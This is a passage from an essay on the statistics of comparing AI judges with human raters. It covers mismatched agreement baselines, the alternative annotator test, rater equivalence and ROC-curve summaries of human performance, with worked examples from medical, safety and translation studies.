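| Kappa with the majority of the four | 0.729 | |
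| Kappa with one person | 0.532 to 0.581 | 0.531 on average |
| Correlation with a mean | 0.698 (all four people) | 0.587 to 0.657 (each person with the other three) |

The main text gives only the 0.729 and notes that it is higher than the figure for any pair of humans. The like-for-like figures are in an appendix. They show that the judge is about as good as another person, or slightly better. In the bottom row the judge still has a small advantage because a mean of four people is less noisy than a mean of three, but by the formula this adds only about 0.02. Xu and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge with a fifth human wouldn't make the measurement more reliable, and the row for single people supports that.

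Xu and colleagues had two people score images for 40 new prompts, with images generated from several kinds of plan for each prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge scored images made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own plan. In the human scores, the difference was 0.03. The judge was biased towards one kind of image, and averaging its agreement over all the images had hidden this. The researchers withdrew their claim that the short description was better.

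In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate figures from computer-science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The test set had 1,200 figures, each with at least three human ratings. The best judge came within one point of the mean human score 93.4% of the time, while two humans came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. Deng and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding from this that the judge outperforms the humans, because the two rates measure different things.

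The average figure in the set scored 8.13, and a "judge" that gives every figure that score comes within one point of the human mean on 87.9% of them. In the mismatched comparison, it would beat the humans by 16 percentage points without looking at a single figure. This is possible because averages of several raters cluster near 8, while individual raters' scores vary more.

The constant also beats the raters in a fairer comparison. When Deng and colleagues scored each rater against the mean of the other raters, the average error was 0.70 points. Against the full panel's mean, the constant's error was 0.565 and the best judge's was 0.418. The raters' target was slightly noisier, but most of the constant's advantage comes from having no scatter, as with the model that always outputs "85%". A judge's error should therefore be compared with a constant's as well as a human's. The best judge does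 have some skill, since its error is about a quarter lower than the constant's. Deng and colleagues say that their numbers can't support a claim of superhuman checking on whether a caption matches its figure, where the raters disagreed most.

AI judges' leads over human raters tend to be small when both are scored against the same labels. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on checking 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three trained raters had already scored every item. Models first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the mean of the three raters, and 36 did. Because a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be consistently too harsh, Han and colleagues then computed each model's kappa with each rater separately instead of using the mean. The best model's kappa averaged 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 between the raters themselves.

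The paper calls this model and three others "super-consistent" because their agreement with the raters was more than one standard deviation above the human average. But three raters make only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation, and the lead is only 0.012. On equal terms, the best of 54 models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Han and colleagues say that unusual consistency could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task.

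### When the mismatch favours the humans

The opposite error is to score raters against a label they helped to make. In the example with five raters who are each 80% accurate, a rater agrees with the majority of all five 81.4% of the time, because the majority includes that rater's own vote. The equally accurate judge, which has no vote, agrees 76.5% of the time, so the humans seem to be five points better. With a panel of three, the false lead is ten points (84.0% against 73.8%).

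Both errors are possible with the same data, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, show. They adapted a test of medical chatbots to Japan, where a good reply to someone with chest pain should say to call 119, not a Brazilian emergency number. An AI grader decides whether each reply meets each criterion. To validate it, two physicians made the same decisions for 77 cases, and a group that included other physicians adjudicated their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with balanced F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight:

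| | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Grader with the adjudicated label | 0.851 |
| One physician with the other | 0.756 |
| First physician with the adjudicated label | 0.858 |
| Second physician with the adjudicated label | 0.898 |

The main text compares the top row with the one below it, and there the grader scores far higher than the physicians. All nine graders in that comparison score above 0.756. But the grader scores lower than both of the bottom two rows, which are in an appendix. Hisada and colleagues do point out that adjudication removes differences of interpretation from the reference label, which partly explains the high scores.

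The physicians' scores against the adjudicated label are no better as a benchmark. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both judged, and the adjudicated label generally repeats what they agreed on. On the other 24.4%, one said "met" and the other "not met", so the adjudicators had to side with exactly one of them each time. The average physician therefore matches the adjudicated label on 75.6% plus half of 24.4%, or 87.8%, whoever was right. The physicians' actual scores, 0.858 and 0.898, average 0.878. This average follows almost entirely from how often the two physicians agreed and gives no further information about how accurate they were. Two physicians who tossed coins would agree half the time and match their own adjudicated label 75% of the time.

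It is still unclear whether the grader is better or worse than a physician. One test would be to score the grader against each physician's original labels and compare the result with 0.756. Another would be to have a third physician, who took no part in the adjudication, label the items, and then score both that physician and the grader against the adjudicated labels.

The possible pairings come down to four:

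| The judge's score is against | The humans' score is against | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's combined label | One another | Judge |
| The panel's combined label | The same label, including their own votes | Humans |
| Each rater singly | One another | Neither |
| The panel's combined label | The combined label of the other raters | Judge, very slightly |

In the leave-one-out test in the bottom row, the judge has a slight advantage unless the study also leaves the same rater out of the judge's reference. This advantage is negligible with the 112 raters of the conversational safety study, but not with only three raters.

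### When predicting the panel is the job

A defender of the common practice could reply that the judge is meant to predict the panel's verdict. A company that wants to know what its users would find offensive needs the average user's opinion, which no single user can reliably supply. If a model estimates that opinion better than one person would, the company should use the model, and it hardly matters whether the advantage comes from insight or from a lack of random variation in its ratings.

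Claim 1 says that the judge predicts a panel's verdict better than one member does, so both must be scored against the same reference. The human figure has to measure how well a person predicts the panel, as Movva and colleagues' 0.51 and the human estimates in Amin and colleagues' experiment do. Agreement between two people doesn't measure this, even when prediction is the whole task. The judge also needs to be compared with a realistic alternative. A company that could afford three raters would have predicted the DICES panel better by averaging their ratings than by using GPT-4.

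Claim 3, that the judge is right more often about a fact, doesn't follow, because a panel's average keeps any misconception its members share. Amin and colleagues define the group's average as the truth, so such misconceptions don't show up in their formula. This definition is reasonable for toxicity, which they treat as subjective, but it wouldn't be for whether a dose of medicine is dangerous.

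The two goals can also conflict. Amin and colleagues found that switching on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates of group opinion worse. When they read the reasoning, they saw that the models tended to drift from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. This drift is a fault in a judge meant to predict people's judgements, but a developer may want it in a judge meant to apply a policy.

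GPT-4's disagreements with the 112 raters pose the same choice. GPT-4 passed some replies that most raters called unsafe, including one that told a user with a question about relationships that open and honest communication is best. To predict the panel's labels better, GPT-4 would have to start flagging replies like that one. This would improve its labels for a company whose policy forbids chatbots to give personal advice, but make them worse for a company that allows it, even though GPT-4's score against the panel would go up.

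## Compare the AI judge with single raters and with panels of growing size

Scoring the judge and the humans against the same labels removes the false advantage, but it doesn't settle how large a real advantage must be to count, or how good a human the judge should have to beat. Two procedures address these questions. The alternative annotator test compares the judge with one rater at a time and checks whether the difference could be due to chance. Rater equivalence compares the judge with panels of growing size until one scores as well as the judge.

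### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a procedure for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The steps are:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, score that rater's label against the labels of the remaining raters, and score the judge's label against the same people. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
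2. Count the items on which the judge was closer to the remaining raters, the items on which the left-out rater was closer, and the ties. The judge's "advantage probability" is the share of items on which it was closer or tied. The rater's is the same with the roles swapped, so ties count for both.
3. Subtract the judge's advantage probability from the rater's, and test whether the result is reliably below an allowance, *ε*, for the money and effort that the judge saves.
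4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among the declared wins at 5% or less, even when the tests depend on one another. They do here, because each rater also helps to score the others.
5. Work out the winning rate, which is the share of raters that the judge beat. The judge passes if it beat at least half of them.

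The reference for both sides excludes the left-out rater's vote, so the judge doesn't get even the slight advantage it had in the earlier leave-one-out comparison.

The test in step 3 is an ordinary *t*-test. Give each item a value of +1 if the rater was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie. If *d* is the mean of these values over *n* items and *s* is their standard deviation, then:

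*t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*)

A large negative *t* counts as a win for the judge. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 18, the rater is closer on 12, and 70 are ties:

| | Judge | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the remaining raters | 18 | 12 |
| Tied | 70 | 70 |
| Advantage probability | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Here *d* is 0.82 − 0.88, or −0.06, and *s* is 0.547, so the standard error is about 0.055. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.15, *t* is about −3.8, and the judge wins easily. With no allowance, *t* is about −1.1, and chance alone would produce a lead this large about one time in seven.

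So the same 100 items show that the judge is good enough for the price, but not that it is better. Calderon and colleagues make this distinction too, recommending an allowance of zero for studies that test whether a model outperforms people. Such studies need more data. With this many ties, a study would need about 500 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of six points, even before the correction for multiple tests.

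The advantage probability is also easy to misread, because ties count for both the judge and the rater. In the example, with 70 ties, the judge has 0.88 and the rater has 0.82, a much smaller gap than 0.88 alone suggests. A paper that reports the judge's figure should report the rater's next to it.

The winning rate does protect against a different mistake, which is to conclude that a model outperforms most people because it beats their average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its winning rate is at most 0.33.

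### Ten datasets, and how much the allowance matters

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten existing datasets. Two of the models couldn't read images, so they sat out two tasks. With plain prompts, the results were:

| Task | Raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
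| Assess emotional support given to queer teenagers | 4 expert | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Pick the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 expert | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Answer questions about how climate articles frame events | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Identify sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Rate summaries of news stories | 3 expert | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
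| Infer star ratings from restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describe abstract figures in words | 50 crowd | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

In total, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. Adding four worked examples to the prompt often helped, and with the best prompting, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. No model passed on the task of picking the better conversation, where GPT-4o had an advantage probability of 0.77 but beat none of the three experts.

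Few of these passes show that a model was better than the raters. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four of the models, all four failed on every one of the ten datasets except the star ratings once the allowance dropped below 0.05. Nearly everything passed when it was above 0.3. Small samples can't explain all of the failures. The raters of the climate articles labelled about 1,900 items each, and with ties as common as in the example above, the test would almost certainly have detected a true lead of five points.

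The models are old, and current ones would probably do better. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) adapted the leave-one-out comparison to newer AI judges that estimate how strongly a text supports a claim. On chatbots' replies, the AI score correlated at 0.72 with the remaining raters' scores, compared with 0.51 for the left-out person's score. On users' prompts, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.77, a result Botas and colleagues call inconclusive. The AI score was the average of two models' scores, so some of its lead over one person may come from averaging.

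Whether a model passes can also depend on which quality the raters are judging. On the skin lesions, all four models passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single result for skin lesions would hide.

A judge can even pass while barely distinguishing between items. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the news story, 89% of the majority ratings were a 5 out of 5. Mistral's small open model gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts', yet it beat all three experts because it tied with them on nearly every item. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so rare labels count for more. However, with the mix of ratings in this dataset, 100 weighted items provide about as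 much statistical information as 14 unweighted ones.

### What the allowance lets through

An allowance of 0.2 permits more than it may seem to. Suppose, for example, that three experts label 100 replies safe or unsafe. They all agree on 70, and each expert is outvoted on 10 of the other 30. The judge sides with the majority on all 30 but contradicts the unanimous panel on 19 of the 70.

The test leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether that expert or the judge is closer to the other two. Whichever expert is left out, the expert is closer on the 19 replies where the judge is the only one to disagree, the judge is closer on the 10 where that expert is, and the other 71 are ties. The judge therefore loses to every expert almost twice as often as it wins, and *d* is +0.09. With the recommended allowance for experts, *t* is (0.09 − 0.20) / 0.053, or about −2.1. This is low enough to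 count as a win against all three experts, even after the correction for multiple tests, so the judge passes with a winning rate of 100%.

Medicine has two older tests for the same situation, and they put this judge in a different light. The statistician G. W. Williams proposed the first in 1976, to compare one rater with a group. Williams' index is a ratio:

*I* = *P*₀ / *P*ₙ

*P*₀ is the average agreement between the new rater and each member of the group, and *P*ₙ is the average agreement over all the pairs within the group. If *P*₀ⱼ is the new rater's agreement with member *j*, and *P*ⱼₖ is the agreement between members *j* and *k* of a group of *n*, then:

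*P*₀ = (1/*n*) Σ *P*₀ⱼ and *P*ₙ = (2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ *P*ⱼₖ, with each pair counted once.

An index of 1 means that the newcomer agrees with the members as well as they agree with one another. In the example, any two experts agree on 80 replies, and the judge agrees with each expert on 71, so the index is 0.71 / 0.80, or 0.89. The best model in the *Judge's Verdict* study has an index of 1.015, with agreement measured by kappa.

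Small samples give wide confidence intervals, so a rule that accepts a judge whenever the interval for its index includes 1 is easiest to satisfy with very little data.

Nancy Obuchowski, a biostatistician who works on medical imaging, developed a test that avoids this problem. Her question is whether doctors could switch from one imaging test to another without disagreeing more about patients than they already do. Applied to an AI judge, the interchangeability test uses the difference between two rates of agreement:

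*γ* = P(two humans agree) − P(the judge and a human agree)

The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and accepts the judge only if the upper end of the confidence interval for *γ* is below it. The judge tends to fail in a small study because the interval is wide, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to switch to the judge. In the example, *γ* is 0.80 − 0.71, or 0.09, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.17, so the judge fails with a margin of five points and would also fail with one of fifteen.

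With three raters and two possible labels, *γ* equals *d* because the alternative annotator test and the interchangeability test measure the same gap, and *ε* serves as the margin. With an *ε* of 0.2, a judge can therefore pass while disagreeing with experts up to 20 percentage points more often than they disagree with each other. That allowance may be sensible when experts are scarce and the labels are for a rough survey, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the judge outperforms the experts.

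The allowance also weakens a safeguard. Calderon and colleagues expect their test to reject most judges when the human raters are inconsistent, because the noise makes it hard to tell whether the judge or a rater is closer to the other raters. That holds if the allowance is small, but a larger one can let a judge pass by guessing. Suppose three raters and the judge all label 100 replies by tossing coins. When the judge is compared with one rater, each is closer to the other two raters on about 12 or 13 replies, so *d* is about 0, with a standard error of 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is about −4 and the judge passes. A study should therefore report how well the raters agree with each other, and repeat the test with no allowance.

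### The ideal judge copies the panel

In the example with three experts, the judge contradicts a unanimous panel on 19 replies. The experts may share a misconception and the judge may be right, but the test counts all 19 replies against the judge.

Calderon and colleagues state this limitation exactly in a theorem in their paper's appendix. A judge reaches the highest possible advantage probability, 1, if it always predicts the panel's majority vote for categorical labels or the panel's mean for numerical ratings.

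With categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority label ties or beats any left-out rater on every item. If the rater voted with the majority, the rater and the judge have the same label, so they tie. If the rater chose another label, that label had no more votes than the majority label. Leaving the rater out removes one vote from the rater's label and none from the majority label, so the judge's label has strictly more support among the remaining raters.

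To score perfectly on this test, a judge must therefore repeat every mistake the panel's majority makes. Judge A, which was right about all 1,000 replies in the first section, could score lower than a copy of the panel. This is a good test of claim 2, that the judge can stand in for a rater. Without an allowance, it is also relevant to claim 1, that the judge predicts a panel's verdict better than one rater does. It can address claim 3, that the judge is right more often, only if true labels replace the remaining raters' labels.

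Calderon and colleagues describe a similar substitution for studies that can afford only one expert. The expert's labels become the reference, and researchers test whether the judge matches them better than non-experts do. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make almost any judge look good this way by recruiting weak non-experts.

### Find the panel that catches up with the judge

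A winning rate doesn't show whether the judge can match a panel, such as the three people a company now has checking each reply. Rater equivalence, the measure that Resnick and colleagues propose, does. The earlier estimate of one and a half raters for GPT-4 relied on a formula for correlations, but the full method uses the labels directly:

1. For each item, set aside one rater's label as the reference.
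2. Draw *k* of the other labels at random, combine them into one label and score it against the reference. Repeat with many different draws and average the scores.
3. Do this for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plot the average score against *k*. Resnick and colleagues call the result a power curve.
4. Score the judge against the same references, and find where the curve first reaches its score.

The curve can reach the judge's score at a panel size between two whole numbers. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means the judge does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of the items and one rater on the rest.

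The raters from the previous section, who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, give a curve that is easy to work out. A panel whose majority is right with probability *a* agrees with one further rater with probability 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.6*a*. If a tied panel tosses a coin, an even-sized panel is no better than a panel with one rater fewer:

| Raters in the panel | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | 11 or 12 | Very many |
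|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one further rater | 68.0% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80% |

The same formula gives the score of a judge that makes independent mistakes, and the curve turns that score into a number of raters:

| Judge's true accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one rater | 68.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Rater equivalence | 1 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.4 | Infinite |

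A small difference in the judge's score can produce a large difference in its rater equivalence. Going from 95% accuracy to 99% adds only 2.4 points to the score but doubles the number of raters the judge is worth. Small errors in the score are magnified too. If the 95% judge scored 76% instead of 77%, its rater equivalence would be 4.8, and if it scored 78%, it would be 8. A study should therefore give a confidence interval for the number of raters as well as for the score.

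These figures also assume conditional independence. A judge that shares the raters' blind spots would look equivalent to more of them.

### Why a poor voting rule flatters the judge

The height of the curve depends on how the panel combines its labels. A bad rule discards information and lowers the panel's scores, so the panel needs more raters to match the judge. Even majority voting discards some information, which is why a second rater does not improve the panel's score in the table above.

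The waste is worse when the judge gives probabilities. Suppose the score is cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. One of the 80% raters has called a reply unsafe, and the panel of one must predict what the next rater will say. If half of all replies are unsafe, the next rater will agree 68% of the time. A prediction of 68% has an average penalty of 0.90 bits, slightly better than the 1 bit for always predicting 50%. But a rule that predicts the share of votes so far would give 100%, and its penalty is infinite the first time the next rater disagrees. Even if the rule stops at 99%, its average penalty is 2.1 bits. A judge that always answered 50% would then beat a human.

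Resnick and colleagues use the rest of the dataset to learn how a panel's votes predict another rater's vote. If items with two "unsafe" votes and one "safe" vote received another "unsafe" vote 90% of the time, the panel predicts a 90% chance of "unsafe" for the next item with those votes. They call this rule the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner because it ignores who cast each vote. They prove that, with enough items, no other way of combining anonymous votes gives a better expected cross-entropy score.

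Resnick and colleagues used votes from Reddit, a site where users vote posts up and down, to show how much the rule for combining raters' choices matters. In an online game, people saw pairs of images from the site and chose the one they preferred. The researchers treated Reddit's vote totals as a classifier that predicts which image a person will choose. With the Bayesian rule, the totals performed as well as 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. With the rule that reports the share of raters who chose each image, they performed as well as 11.41 raters. The classifier was the same in both comparisons, but the second rule produced weaker predictions from the raters' choices.

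Their case study of Wikipedia comments is closer to the work of a safety judge. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the Wikimedia Foundation had collected labels for 23,179 comments, with 10 to 20 people judging whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Jigsaw's classifier gave each comment a probability of being an attack. In a random sample of 2,000 comments, the classifier was equivalent to 4.24 raters. After Resnick and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to match how often people chose "attack", it was equivalent to 7.63. The adjustment hardly changed how well the classifier ranked the comments, so most of the gain came from more accurate probabilities.

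The original study of this classifier placed it between a panel of three and a panel of five. The two results don't conflict, because that study scored everything against the majority vote of ten raters and used a sample with extra comments from blocked users. The curve is nearly flat around 7.63, so the confidence interval there is wide. But even the lower figure of 4.24 is a much stronger result than beating one person.

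The method can also reveal that a classifier with respectable scores is weak. One such classifier, which judged the credibility of news events from tweets, had reported precision and recall of 50 to 75%. Its rater equivalence was 0.48, so it was about as informative as asking one person about every second event.

### An AI jury against a second panel of doctors

Resnick and colleagues' panels are simulations in which raters vote without talking. A real panel of experts is a more demanding comparator. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) used one in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* to test a "jury" of three AI models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3).

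Rouillard and colleagues had panels of two specialists study 300 cases from South African public hospitals and agree on a diagnosis for each. The panels then scored diagnoses made by AI models, and some made by the hospitals' own doctors, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A jury of three AI models scored the same diagnoses, and its score was the mean of the three models' scores. A second set of expert panels also scored 30 of the AI diagnoses. The researchers compared the jury's scores and the second panels' scores with those of the first panels. Both the jury and the second panels worked from the first panels' diagnosis and reasoning, without the full case files.

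To compare them, the researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the 30 shared cases and counted how often the jury did better. Calibration here means adjusting the jury's scores with a rising curve fitted to the first panels' scores:

| Resamples in which the jury did better | Diagnosis | Other possible diagnoses | Reasoning | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, before calibration | 76% | 86% | 99.7% | 90% |
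| Average offset, before calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average offset, after calibration | 84% | 78% | 97% | 43% |
| Typical error, before calibration | 73% | 57% | 94% | 89% |
| Typical error, after calibration | 95% | 98% | 100% | 95% |

The first row is the best evidence for the jury, because a rank correlation ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall. The jury ranked the diagnoses more like the first panels than the second panels did, clearly so for reasoning and less clearly for the diagnosis itself. But the jury was too strict, scoring about a point lower than the first panels over the full set of cases, while the second panels' scores were much closer.

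Calibration removed the offset, and Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the calibrated jury matches or outperforms the second panels on every measure. But calibration also made the comparison uneven, because the jury's scores had been fitted to the first panels' habits and the second panels' scores had not. A hospital that can calibrate its judge is right to do so, and can use the calibrated figures to judge what to expect. The uncalibrated figures are a fairer test of whether the jury is the better rater. Either way, the study supports claim 1, with a stronger human comparator than usual but only 30 cases.

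Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel thought that a diagnosis put the patient at high risk and another evaluator rated its safety at least three points higher. The jury made such errors on 4.2% of the high-risk diagnoses (about 4 of 95) and the second panels on 16.7% (apparently 2 of 12). They estimate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower, but one error fewer would have halved the second panels' rate. The jury's strictness also lowers its error rate, since an evaluator who gives lower safety scores to everything will rarely rate a dangerous diagnosis as safe.

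Some of the ratings counted as severe errors may be correct. In one case, the first panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score because it thought tuberculosis had been left out, but tuberculosis was on the list. An AI model that read the list correctly and rated the diagnosis as safe was marked down.

### Translation metrics that rank above people

Machine translation researchers have long used automatic judges, which they call metrics. They rank each metric by how well it agrees with human judgments of translation quality. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human evaluators to the ranking and scored people and metrics against the same human reference. The best metrics often ranked level with the human evaluators or higher.

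Proietti and colleagues say this suggests parity, but they give several reasons for caution and ask whether the field can still reliably measure improvements. One reason for doubt is that metrics may benefit here from the low scatter that helped models predict group opinion. Another is that a human evaluator's rank depends on that person's skill and care, and on whether they followed the same instructions as the reference raters. And once metrics rank above careful people, we can't tell from closer agreement with the same raters whether a metric recognises better translations or has learned those raters' habits.

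The result also depends on the task. *Parity* in ranking translations need not extend to finding their errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compared the translation errors marked by a human evaluator and several AI evaluators with a human reference. The human found 47% of the reference errors, while four AI evaluators prompted without examples found between 20% and 26%. Two of those four marked fewer passages than the human but were more precise, with about 54% of their marks matching a reference error against 44% of the human's. The human also identified the better of two translations more often, at 75% against 59 to 63%.

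## Summarise the human raters by a curve, not by averaged error rates

In the translation study, the human evaluator found more errors than four AI evaluators but also marked more passages than two of them, so part of that lead may come from marking more readily. Human raters also differ in how readily they flag replies. A strict rater needs less evidence to flag a reply than a lenient one does, yet both may be equally good at telling unsafe replies from safe ones.

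Averaging the error rates of such raters makes them look less skilled than they are, even if the study scores everyone against true labels.

### How a curve separates skill from strictness

Suppose a rater judges how dangerous each reply is and flags those above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises the rater's sensitivity but also raises the false alarm rate, the share of safe replies that the rater flags (1 minus specificity). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. A more skilled rater has a higher curve, while changing the cutoff only moves a rater along the same curve.

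When an AI judge gives each reply a score, researchers can try any cutoff and plot the results as a curve, but a person who only answers "safe" or "unsafe" gives them a single point.

To draw a curve through a single point, researchers have to assume a shape. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, describe the usual assumption, which is that the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two overlapping bell curves. If the two have the same spread, skill comes down to one number, *d*, the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Then:

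sensitivity = Φ(*d* + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Now take a lenient rater who flags 60% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones, and a strict rater who flags 95% and 40%. The formula gives *d* = 1.90 for both, so they are equally skilled:

| | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 5% | 60% |
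| Strict rater | 40% | 95% |
| Average of the two | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Their shared curve at the average false alarm rate | 22.5% | 87% |

An AI judge with the same skill and a cutoff that gives 22.5% false alarms would catch 87% of the unsafe replies, so it would seem to beat the "average human" by ten points. But if its makers moved the cutoff to match either rater's false alarm rate, it would catch the same share of unsafe replies as that rater, 60% or 95%.

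Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) point out that this follows from Jensen's inequality. If *f* is a curve that bows upwards and *x*ⱼ is the false alarm rate of rater *j*, then:

mean of *f*(*x*ⱼ) < *f*(mean of *x*ⱼ)

The two sides are equal only if all the raters have the same false alarm rate. On a graph, the average of two points lies on the straight line between them, and the curve passes above that line. Adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of a point that is too low.

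Averaging accuracy instead of error rates has the same problem. If half the replies are unsafe, both raters in the example are 77.5% accurate, while an equally skilled judge with a cutoff midway between theirs is 83% accurate.

The averaged point is still the result a company would get by sending each reply to one of these two raters at random. It would catch 77.5% of the unsafe replies, with a false-alarm rate of 22.5%. Switching to the judge would catch ten more of every hundred unsafe replies, which supports claim 4, that using the judge leads to better decisions. But the gain comes entirely from using one cutoff instead of two, so the company could also get it by training both raters to apply the same standard.

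### Five medical comparisons, reanalysed

Medical researchers were comparing AI with doctors before anyone used AI judges, and they have often averaged the doctors' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review as finding that at least 70% of publications comparing AI models with people reported naive averages of this kind. That review, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), covered 81 non-randomised studies of medical imaging, and 61 of their abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

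Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary ROC curve to the doctors' results in each of five well-known studies. For three of the studies, they also compared the area under the doctors' curve with the area under the model's. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AI model | Doctors' summary curve (95% interval) |
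|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Abnormalities on knee scans | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the "average dermatologist" fell inside the model's curve, which made the model look better. The dermatologists' summary curve has a larger area than the model's. Judging by the summary curve's shape, only 4 of the 22 dermatologists did worse than the "average dermatologist", so that average described the group poorly.

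The chest X-ray study reported that its model was significantly better than the average radiologist. The radiologists' averaged point was close to the summary curve, so averaging did little harm. But the study had only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, and the interval for the radiologists easily includes the model's 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer conclude that the evidence for a meaningful difference is not compelling, although they lacked the data for a formal test.

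Averaging understated the raters' performance by more in a study of breast cancer screening, where the averaged point fell below the whole confidence band of the summary curve. In a study of 301 dermatologists, the averaged points were also well below the curves for every level of experience.

For most of the studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each doctor's sensitivity and specificity by eye from published figures. Only the study of 301 dermatologists supplied raw data. The skin cancer and chest X-ray models also had no published confidence intervals for their areas under the curve. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that averaging understates doctors' skill, but weaker evidence that the dermatologists were better than the model by 0.03.

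### Fitting the curve

The method comes from meta-analysis, where statisticians combine several studies of one diagnostic test. Here each rater takes the place of a study. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Oakden-Rayner describes the usual version, which works roughly like this:

1. Make a two-by-two table for each rater against the true labels, and work out the rater's sensitivity and false alarm rate.
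2. Convert both rates to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which makes the bowed curve much closer to a straight line.
3. Fit a random-effects model to the pairs. It estimates how sensitivity and false alarms rise together across raters, and separates real differences between raters from the noise in each rater's table. Raters who labelled more items count for more.
4. Convert the result back to ordinary rates and draw the curve with its confidence band.

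Standard software does all of this once it has the tables, but the researcher still has to choose the shape of the curve. For the two raters in the example, a straight line in log-odds gives a sensitivity of 89% at the average false alarm rate, compared with 87% for the bell curves. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a family of curves in which sensitivity is the false alarm rate raised to a power, *θ*. Averaging the two raters' *θ* gives 84%. All three are well above 77.5%, but a study that claims a lead of two or three points should check that the lead holds for other curve shapes.

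### When there are only a few raters

Most studies calculate the uncertainty in human performance from the number of items and ignore the number of raters. Suppose four raters each label the same 1,000 unsafe replies, and their average sensitivity is 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between raters. Treating the 4,000 labels as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1 point. But another four raters could easily have given a different average. The standard error from the choice of raters is 15/√4, or 7.5 points, and with so few raters the interval is about ±24 points. More replies would barely narrow it, but twenty raters would bring it down to about ±7.

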